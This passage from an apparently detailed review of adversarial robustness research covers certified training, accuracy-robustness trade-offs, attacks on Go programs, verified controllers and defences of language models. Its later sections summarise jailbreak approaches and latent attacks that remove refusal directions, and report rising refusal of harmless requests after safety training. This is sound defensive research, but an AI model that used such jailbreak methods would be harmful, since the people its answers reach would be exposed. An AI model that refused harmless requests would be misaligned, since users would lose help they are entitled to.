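The student learns useful features from a teacher that the verifier can hardly certify, and the bounds in the student's own loss keep the student verifiable. The teacher's robustness matters, since De Palma got worse results with ordinarily trained teachers. The student gains only part of the teacher's accuracy. Distillation closed about 43% of the gap in standard accuracy between CC-IBP and the teacher on TinyImageNet, about 21% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and only 4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

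Melis and colleagues use the teacher more simply in their method, AD-CERT. They train the student's class probabilities on the attacked image to match the teacher's on the clean one, and add the IBP loss with a small weight. They argue that this gives the student a gentler target. If the teacher assigns 80% to one class and 10% to another, the ideal gap between the student's logits for those classes is log 8, or about 2.08, whereas ordinary cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap grows.

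The student must be trained on attacked images to become robust. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255, Melis and colleagues left out the IBP loss and trained the student to match its teacher on clean images only. The student had higher standard accuracy than the teacher, but only 0.52% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the teacher's 42.48%. Using attacked images for the student raised its AutoAttack accuracy to 41.64%.

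Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher and library. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, AD-CERT reached 65.20% certified accuracy and CC-Dist 59.80%, though CC-Dist's standard accuracy was 1.8 points higher. The comparison probably understates CC-Dist, which reached 64.43% certified accuracy in De Palma's own experiments. Melis and colleagues ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and they acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the gap.

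Better tuning has sometimes helped as much as distillation from a teacher network. On TinyImageNet, the MTL-IBP network of Kaulen and colleagues reached 30.67% certified accuracy without a teacher, compared with 28.19% for AD-CERT and 27.61% for CC-Dist, which both use one. CC-Dist's standard accuracy was about four points higher, however. The figures also come from different verifiers and time limits, and Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images. De Palma's comparison with and without a teacher is therefore better evidence for distillation than any ranking across papers. Kaulen and colleagues did not include distillation in their search, so it is unclear how much a teacher would add to a well-tuned method.

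## What do these methods cost, and what limits them?

Nearly every method described so far lowers accuracy on unperturbed images. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training lowered a CIFAR-10 network's standard accuracy by eight points, and training on interval bounds against perturbations of the same size can lower it by more than 40. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the task or from the way networks learn it. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack, but a correlation among existing networks can't show whether a network could be both accurate and robust.

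### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where no classifier can have both. The label y is +1 or −1, and the input has two kinds of features:

- One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise.
- Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

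With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for standard accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, here 0.06, can shift every weak feature towards the wrong label. The means of these features become −0.03y, as they would be under the opposite label. A shift of 0.06 barely changes the strong feature, whose values are +1 and −1.

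The conflict arises on inputs where the strong feature points to one label and the weak features to the other. Without an attack, these make up 5% of inputs, and the weak features are right. Under attack they make up 95%, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell which situation it is in. If its standard accuracy is 99%, it errs on at most 1% of ordinary inputs, so it can side with the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts. Its accuracy under attack is then at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. In general, a classifier with standard error e has robust accuracy of at most

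p × e / (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the strong feature is right. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

More data can't remove this conflict, because it lies in the data distribution itself. Tsipras and colleagues also trained real networks on datasets of different sizes. With few images, adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. With the full datasets, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy, which fits their explanation but doesn't establish that photographs contain the same conflict. People recognize photographs accurately, and most small changes don't fool them, but Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks may still depend on fragile features even where a robust and accurate classifier exists.

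### Are image classes far enough apart for both?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether real images are far enough apart for such a classifier to exist. For each image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image of a different class. A classifier can be robust on both images only if they are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. The table gives the smallest distance they found, excluding a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

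| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to the training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| House numbers | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

They then proved that a perfect classifier exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart. It computes the distance from the input to the nearest member of each class and picks the class with the smallest distance. For an unaltered image, the distance to its own class is 0 and the distance to any other class is at least 2r. A change smaller than r keeps the distance to its own class below r and the distance to any other class above r, so the label stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, or 27/255, more than three times the usual limit on the size of a change.

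Tsipras and colleagues' task does not meet this condition, because its normal distributions overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

I'd put it more narrowly: the measurements remove one reason for thinking the trade-off inevitable.

 

In ℓ∞, two CIFAR-10 photographs count as far apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by at least 0.212. The classifier in the proof also requires the distance to every possible member of a class, including images nobody has collected. Using distances to the training images instead turns it into a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image.

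Their training experiments suggest that the difficulty is generalizing to new images. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of training images correctly under PGD, but only 43.5% of test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised TRADES's accuracy under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3% with no loss of standard accuracy. On the house numbers, with a lower weight on stability, it raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. Dropout did not improve the robustness of plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

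### A robust classifier can exist and still be hard to learn

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) constructed a task that partly reconciles the two positions. Every input has d − 1 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. An arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label.

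A classifier can label every unperturbed input correctly by using either the tiny feature or the rule, but only the rule is robust, since a tiny change can fool a classifier that uses the tiny feature. Learning the rule requires seeing nearly every combination of features, because the label of one combination can't be inferred from the label of another. With 23 features, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. Averaged over all possible rules, robust accuracy can't exceed 50.6%, which is barely better than guessing.

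CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on different subsets, and certified the second network at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard accuracy, ordinary network | Certified accuracy, 1-Lipschitz network |
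|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |

The components that account for only 2% of the variance are enough for 85% standard accuracy, but small perturbations can overwhelm them. A robust network has to rely on the larger components, which are harder to generalize from.

The restricted architecture does not explain the drop in accuracy. Prach and Lampert trained one 1-Lipschitz design with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% standard accuracy and no certified accuracy, and the other gave 76.8% standard accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. Similar networks could also fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, so they had enough capacity for the existing data.

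### How far more data and computation help

Prach and Lampert also trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data added about five points of certified accuracy. Extra computation without extra data helped much less.

The gain of five points per doubling of the training data does not seem to hold for long. Adding a million generated images to the 50,000 real ones doubles the data 4.4 times, which at that rate would raise certified accuracy from 62% to about 84%. The best 1-Lipschitz network that Prach and Lampert cite, trained with a million generated images, reached 78.1%, and part of its lead came from a better design. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters, has since reached 81.7%. In Prach and Lampert's own experiments, the gains from generated images eventually shrank unless the network grew too. The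 lower quality of the generated images may also have contributed.

For adversarial training, the most thorough study is by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images from generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with formulas whose simplest form is

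A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. In one of their formulas, worse images raise B and E.

With good images, the fit implies that network size (N) and dataset size (D) should each grow roughly with the square root of the computation. The previous record network was too large for its data. A network less than a third of its size, using the same computation, scored about one point higher under AutoAttack. A larger run with 300 million generated images produced the network that leads RobustBench, with a score of 73.71%.

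Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated that accuracy would level off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance, which they also put near 90%, would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors of the time. That is nearly a billion times the computation used for their best network, which took a little over 10²¹ operations. Different formulas gave similar limits, but they all rely on much the same training runs and one family of architectures. The 10³⁰ figure is therefore better treated as a sign that scaling the 2024 recipe is hopeless than as a forecast. Newer results are consistent with slow progress. The 2025 transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97%, 1.3 points above Bartoldson and colleagues' best network.

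A limit below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer show the class on their label. To check, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 64%, 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. That agreement may be partly luck, since the human figure comes from three raters and from attacks on one network.

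With GPT-4 as a fourth rater, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because too few raters could recognize the labelled class. Excluding those images raises the network's accuracy under attack to 79.49%. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is therefore probably large enough to change the true label of some images, contrary to the assumption behind RobustBench.

### When a network is not sensitive enough

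A network that ignores every small change will make mistakes when a small change alters the true class. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe an extreme case, a classifier that outputs the same class for every image. No perturbation can change its prediction, but it is useless. They argue that accuracy should be weighed together with excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance (ignoring changes that matter).

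A less extreme example is an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. This removes most small changes, much as the thresholding network of Mądry and colleagues does. But a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person can become the same image if the strokes that distinguish them are faint enough.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this with human labels. For a given digit, their method does the following:

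1. Take training digits of other classes, and rotate and shift them slightly.
2. Find the one closest to the original.
3. Change the original towards it, within the budget.

They made 100 such images for each type of change, and one of them also altered some digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mix of altered and ordinary digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. The last two columns of the table show how often networks agreed with people on images whose label had changed. The PGD network was trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, so only the middle row tests it within its budget.

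| Change | People gave a new label | Ordinary network agreed | PGD-trained network agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% |

A formal guarantee does not prevent the problem, because a correct proof can cover images that have become different digits. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 images altered automatically for that budget, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

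One person made the images by hand, and the perturbation budgets are large because MNIST pixels are mostly black or white. But even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. Rotating and shifting the digits during training reduced the problem but did not solve it.

Similar problems may arise on photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. The perfect classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof would keep its label for changes of up to 27/255, so it could count as robust on pictures that people would label differently. CIFAR-10's classes are far apart partly because the dataset contains few of the images that lie between them.

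A better measure of distance would help, but finding a perfect one is as hard as classification. Under a perfect measure, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, so one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of the nearest example.

### Resistance to other kinds of change

Robustness transfers unevenly from one norm to another. The ℓ∞-trained ImageNet network of Wang, Li and colleagues was much more robust to ℓ2 attacks than to ℓ1 attacks. Even within one norm, robustness can disappear when perturbations are slightly larger than those used in training, as it did for the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

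Everyday changes to an image can be much larger than the usual perturbation budgets. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by a tenth of the pixel range changes every value by 25.5/255, about three times the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The ℓ2 norm of that change is 5.5, or 11 times the usual budget of 0.5. A guarantee for either budget does not cover the brighter picture.

Training a network on two kinds of perturbation at once does not necessarily make it robust to both. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared joint training methods on CIFAR-100, using ℓ∞ attacks and an attack that shifts colours across the whole image.

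| Method | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack | Accuracy under colour attack |
|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% |

RAMP resisted ℓ∞ attacks as well as a network trained only on them, but it had almost no resistance to colour changes, while MNG had the opposite weakness. TaFD, the method proposed in the study, predicts the type of attack from the image's frequencies and sends the image through layers specialized for that type. It is more balanced, but it loses nearly half of RAMP's ℓ∞ robustness.

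Xie and colleagues explain the conflict through the input gradient. To separate the classes, the gradient needs a certain slope C along some useful direction u. Resistance to small ℓ2 changes requires the gradient to be as short as possible, and the shortest one that works has length C/‖u‖. Resistance to colour changes requires the gradient to be at right angles to every colour direction. If u makes an angle θ with the space of colour directions, the shortest gradient that meets both requirements has length

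C / (‖u‖ × sin θ).

At an angle of 30°, the gradient has to be twice as long, which doubles the first-order vulnerability to ℓ2 changes. The argument assumes that the useful direction is partly a colour direction, which is plausible for photographs. It applies only to small changes and to networks that are completely insensitive to colour, so it explains why a conflict can arise but does not predict how large it will be.

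### The exponential misalignment argument

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) trace adversarial examples to the huge number of images that a network assigns to each class. They consider all the images that a network labels as, say, "cat" with a probability above 90%. They sample from this set by starting with random noise and following the gradient until the probability passes 90%.

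They measure the dimension of a set mainly by how evenly its variance spreads over different directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, the participation ratio is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The participation ratio is 3 for three equal variances but only 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. On ImageNet, it was more than 130,000 for a network and about 20 for photographs of one class. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, gave similarly high values for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

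Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch exponential because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A set that extends in nearly every direction should also pass close to any given image. In a simplified model with ellipsoids, the squared distance from a random image to the set falls from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rises to the maximum. But an ℓ∞ change of 8/255, the usual budget, has a squared length of at most 3, so this model alone does not explain adversarial examples within that budget.

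The theory predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional classes. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, as accuracy under AutoAttack rose, dimension fell and the distance from random images increased. The most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250. For a few of their lowest-dimensional classes, the sampled images looked like horses, dogs or deer, whereas those from ordinary networks looked like noise.

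Part of the correlation may come from the sampling method. If a tiny change to random noise is enough to make an ordinary network classify it as a cat, the resulting sample is still almost entirely noise, which varies in every direction. A high participation ratio then partly reflects that the network is easy to fool. The 90% threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach, since they typically give the correct class a probability of only 60% to 70%.

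The comparison with people has a similar weakness. A person still sees a cat after any tiny change to the pixels of a cat image, so the set of images that people call cats also extends in all 3,072 directions, though not far in most of them. Photographs of cats make up only a small part of that set.

One of the 18 networks is also evidence against the strongest version of the claim. It had 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, yet the participation ratios of its classes ranged from 1,397 to 3,016. A network can therefore become considerably more robust while its classes remain far higher-dimensional than photographs. Salvatore and colleagues did not train a network to reduce the dimension directly, which would better test whether high dimension causes the fragility or only accompanies it.

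## Do the methods work beyond image classifiers?

Adversarial training and verification work well together on small neural controllers. A controller reads a few measurements, such as an angle and a speed, and outputs a command, such as a motor torque. With so few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges into small pieces and check each piece. Go-playing programs and language models are much harder to protect, and almost all the evidence for their robustness comes from testing them with attacks.

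### Controllers trained and verified together

The usual way to prove that a controlled system is stable is to find a function V of its state that behaves like energy. V must be zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and must decrease at every time step (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*). α,β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier that won VNN-COMP, can treat the controller, the physics and V as one large network and check that V decreases from every state in a box-shaped region.

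Disturbances complicate this. Suppose the state is a single number x. At each step the controller halves x, and then a disturbance adds d, which is between −0.1 and 0.1, so the next state is 0.5x + d. Take V = x². Without the disturbance, V falls to a quarter of its value at each step, but the disturbance can raise V from 0 to 0.01. A state between −0.2 and 0.2 still stays in that range, because the next state is at most 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 away from 0. So even with disturbances, one can look for a region that the system never leaves, and for a limit on how much a disturbance of a given size can raise V.

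Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and V together to satisfy both conditions. Their V is a quadratic function multiplied by a factor from a small neural network. The factor can't fall below one half, so V is positive away from the target by construction. The method has six steps:

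1. Start with a controller and a quadratic V from an older method based on matrix inequalities, and choose a box of states.
2. Use PGD to find the lowest value of V on the faces of the box. Call it ρ. The region where V is at most ρ then fits inside the box.
3. Draw random states and disturbances, and use PGD to find others that violate the conditions as badly as possible. Store the worst ones for reuse.
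4. Update the controller and V to reduce the violations at both kinds of points. An extra term makes the region grow by penalizing selected nearby states that lie outside it.
5. When PGD has found no violation for several rounds in a row, simulate the system from a larger box and expand the current box to contain the runs that reach the target. Stop training when the box no longer grows.
6. Freeze the networks and search for the largest ρ that α,β-CROWN can verify. PGD first rules out values of ρ for which it can find a counterexample.

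PGD is needed in step 3 because the violations may occupy such a small part of the box that random samples miss them.

Junnarkar and colleagues tested the method on one system, a simulated pendulum that the controller has to balance upright. The motor is barely strong enough to hold the pendulum horizontal. One experiment adds a disturbance of up to a tenth of the maximum torque, and the other lets the applied torque differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the area of the verified region, in radians times radians per second, and the total computing time.

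| Method | Area, disturbance | Time | Area, torque error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 2 seconds | 0.80 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN without training | 8.2 | 9 minutes | 6.0 | 21 minutes |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 36 minutes | 7.1 | 106 minutes |
| Training V and the controller | 12.5 | 32 minutes | 8.1 | 115 minutes |

Junnarkar and colleagues emphasize that their largest region is 78 times the size of the one found with matrix inequalities. Most of that gain comes from the verifier, which makes the region 51 times larger before any training. Training then enlarges it by another 52%, or by 35% in the experiment with torque errors.

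The gap between attack results and verified results is far smaller here than for the adversarially trained CNN-7. After joint training in the disturbance experiment, PGD found no violation in a region of area 13.1, and α,β-CROWN verified 12.5 of that area. The proof covers every state in the verified region, so no new proofs are required while the controller runs.

The guarantee applies to a model of the pendulum that advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, and a real pendulum may behave differently. The limit on the effect of disturbances is also loose. Under a constant disturbance of the maximum size, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 in angle and speed combined, so the guarantee that the pendulum stays in the region is probably more useful. The system has only four state variables, two for the pendulum and two for the controller's memory, and the results don't show how the method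 would perform on a much larger one.

### Go programs and new opponents

Game-playing agents face an opponent who can make any legal move, so there is no perturbation budget. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) trained an opponent that beat it in 97% of games. This opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe until the group can no longer be saved.

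Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added hand-made positions from the ring attack to the program's training games.
- The team ran nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.
- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, in case convolutions caused the weakness.

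The team then trained new adversaries against each defended program. The results depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in visits. The team estimates that KataGo is superhuman at 64 visits or more. The table gives the adversaries' win rates, with the defended program's visits in brackets. "Old adversary" means the original one, except in the nine-round row, where it means the last adversary the program had trained against.

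| Defence | Old adversary | New adversary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% (4,096) | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 91% (512), 65% (4,096) |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of training | under 5% (256) | 81% (512), 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

Both kinds of adversarial training protected KataGo well against the attacks it had trained on, but neither stopped new ones. Most of the new adversaries used another version of the ring attack. The one that won 91% of games used a different attack. In it, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Training that adversary took 6% as much computation as training the program it beat.

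The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds of training, the adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The 42% at 65,536 visits came from a different adversary, the last of the nine rounds. That adversary needed about a quarter of the computation used to train KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no built-in trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because a program that blunders against a weak opponent is playing badly. The difficulty seems to be generalization. People see the versions of the ring attack as much alike and can easily learn to defend against all of them, but KataGo's defence against one version carried over poorly to the next.

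They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so finding attacks faster would help most. But even if every known adversary had a low win rate, a new one could still win.

### Why text has no natural budget

Norm budgets make sense for images because pixel values vary almost continuously and a small enough change leaves the subject of the picture unchanged. Text has neither property. No character lies halfway between two letters, and inserting a character changes the length of the input. Adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while translating a request into another language changes every word but keeps the meaning.

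For chatbots, the main concern is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They may use role play, another language or computer code, and many look nothing like the original request. Adversarial training on such prompts requires a search over word sequences, which is slow and can't cover every approach.

Researchers have therefore moved the attack inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then computes new lists, called activations. Embeddings and activations vary continuously, so gradient methods work on them much as they do on pixels. Latent adversarial training adds a vector v of fixed length to the activations h:

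h′ = h + λ × v/‖v‖.

The attacker chooses the direction of v to make a harmful answer likely, and training teaches the model to refuse despite the change. This is the same min-max objective, with λ as the perturbation budget. But many of these altered activations don't correspond to any actual prompt, and a real prompt may change the activations in ways that adding a single vector cannot.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

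Most latent attacks push the model towards one fixed harmful answer or remove one internal direction associated with refusal. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this exposes the model to too few kinds of failure. Their attack trains many directions at once and needs no example of a harmful answer. It works as follows:

1. Add each direction to an early layer while the model processes a batch of harmful requests.
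2. Measure the average change that each direction causes in a later layer, and make these changes the columns of a matrix.
3. Adjust the directions to increase the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The sum is large when the changes are strong and different. For two changes of length 1, the sum is 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles. After this training, some directions led the model to answer in another language, and others led it to answer in code or in character.

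The model then learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions. On harmless requests, a second term keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of the original model.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on three models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, using seven published jailbreak methods. An automatic grader scored how much each answer helped with the harmful request. The harm scores below are averages over the seven jailbreak methods, so they measure average severity rather than the share of harmful answers. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model refused. The last column is average accuracy on standard tests of science, mathematics and truthfulness.

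| Model | Training | Harm score | Over-refusal | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 29.4 | 5.6% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed harmful answer | 10.2 | 21.5% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 4.1 | 12.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 15.7 | 10.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed harmful answer | 6.6 | 38.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Chen and colleagues | 4.2 | 19.5% | 63.1% |
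| Mistral-7B | Original | 50.8 | 1.2% | 58.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed harmful answer | 12.7 | 4.7% | 56.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Chen and colleagues | 5.3 | 4.2% | 57.3% |

Both kinds of training greatly reduced harmful answers, but they also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Three other latent methods from 2025 and 2026 had the same side effect on all three models. Test accuracy fell less, by at most about five points. The training required modest computation for models of this size, since the team changed only a small set of added weights and generally used one graphics processor.

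An experiment on Qwen supports the argument about variety. Training with the 64 most dissimilar of 512 directions worked as well as training with all 512, and both worked better than training with one direction aimed at a fixed answer. Ordinary training on the same refusals, without an attack, reached the lowest training loss but left the model much easier to jailbreak.

All seven jailbreak methods predate this defence, and the history of image defences suggests that an attack designed against it would do better. On Qwen and Mistral, the highest remaining harm scores, between 11 and 12, came from a method that revises its prompts in response to the model's answers.

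A model that refuses more requests is not necessarily safer. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 language models, found almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Over-refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, and several models almost never complied with harmful requests. This doesn't contradict the results of Chen and colleagues, because the audit compares models from different developers, while the table shows how training a single model to resist attacks changes it.

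### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A built-in Lipschitz bound would give a guarantee without any attacks, as it does for 1-Lipschitz image networks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, however, and their central operation has no global Lipschitz constant. This operation, dot-product attention, replaces the vector for each token with a weighted average over all the tokens:

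softmax( X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d ) X W_V.

X has one row per token, d is the dimension of the vectors that the scores compare, and the W matrices are learned. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. X affects both the weights and the values being averaged, so a change in one token can shift the weights between values that are very far apart.

A small example shows the effect. Let each token be a single number, set all the learned weights to 1, and take the tokens q, a and −a. The first output is an average of the three numbers, with weights proportional to e^(q²), e^(qa) and e^(−qa). At q = 0 the weights are equal and the output is 0. The slope of the output with respect to q is

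(1 + 2a²)/3.

The slope is 1 for a = 1, 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. Since a can be any number, the slope has no upper bound.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a ball of fixed radius. According to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025), this is enough in practice because a model has a finite set of possible inputs. But that constant can still be far too large to certify robustness.

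Several substitutes for dot-product attention have a global bound, but each gives something up:

- L2 attention computes its scores from the squared distance between tokens. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) gives a bound that grows like √n × log n for n tokens, so going from a thousand tokens to a million makes it about 63 times larger.
- LipsFormer uses a form of cosine similarity, and also replaces the standard normalization layers and residual connections. Brau and colleagues consider such designs better suited to stabilizing training than to certification.
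- *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) describes a transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in one token, the query, as long as the rest of the text stays fixed. If the rest changes too, the paper guarantees only that some finite constant exists.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, measured how much accuracy a language model with 145 million parameters loses when its Lipschitz constant is bounded. They divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, removed the normalization layers, and limited the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. An ordinary model of this size predicted the next token correctly 39.4% of the time, compared with 21.2% for a model with a Lipschitz bound of 10. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

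That bound is probably very loose. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Small bounds are possible on easier tasks. Newhouse and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on Shakespeare's works that reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. But these bounds are based on distances between vectors, and replacing one word can move its vector a long way.

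### Certificates for text edits

A certificate for text can be based on the number of character edits. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, built text classifiers with a known Lipschitz constant for this distance.

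Interval bounds work badly for character edits to text. An edit can occur at any position, so a box of embeddings has to let every character vary at once. The box then contains every text of the same length, and it can't represent insertions or deletions.

The method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues extends the edit distance to sequences of vectors. Replacing vector a with vector b costs ‖a − b‖, and inserting or deleting a costs ‖a‖. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant for this distance, and the product of these constants bounds the whole network. If G is the resulting constant for the margin m, the prediction is safe for

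m/G edits, rounded down.

With a margin of 2.5 and G = 1, no pair of edits can change the label. The network divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

On AG-News, a set of news items sorted by topic, the best classifier had 74.8% standard accuracy. The method certified 38.8% of the items as robust to one edit and 13.9% as robust to two. Trying every possible single edit, up to 85,686 texts per item, showed that the true figure for one edit was 62.1%. This exhaustive check took 29 seconds per item, while the certificate took about a hundredth of a second. For two edits there can be billions of texts, so trying them all is impractical.

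Certified accuracy varies widely between datasets. For two edits, the best result was 75.3% on long fake-news articles, measured on only 50 samples, compared with 6.8% on film reviews and 1.8% on single sentences from reviews. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because one character matters less in them. The constraint also greatly reduces accuracy. On the single sentences, networks reached 86% to 89% with ordinary training and 63% to 67% with the constraint, while always guessing the same class would give about 56%.

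All these classifiers have a single convolutional layer. The certificates are difficult to extend to transformers, partly because of attention and partly because changing one character can alter how a whole word splits into tokens. Other researchers have verified transformer classifiers against synonym swaps, and randomized smoothing can give probabilistic certificates for edits.

The largest language model with a formal bound in these studies is the 145-million-parameter transformer, and its bound limits only how fast its output scores change with its input. The edit certificates cover much smaller networks and simple labels such as a news topic. Neither guarantee addresses whether a chatbot will give a harmful answer. For models with billions of parameters, the evidence on that question comes from tests such as Chen and colleagues', which measure resistance to known jailbreaks.
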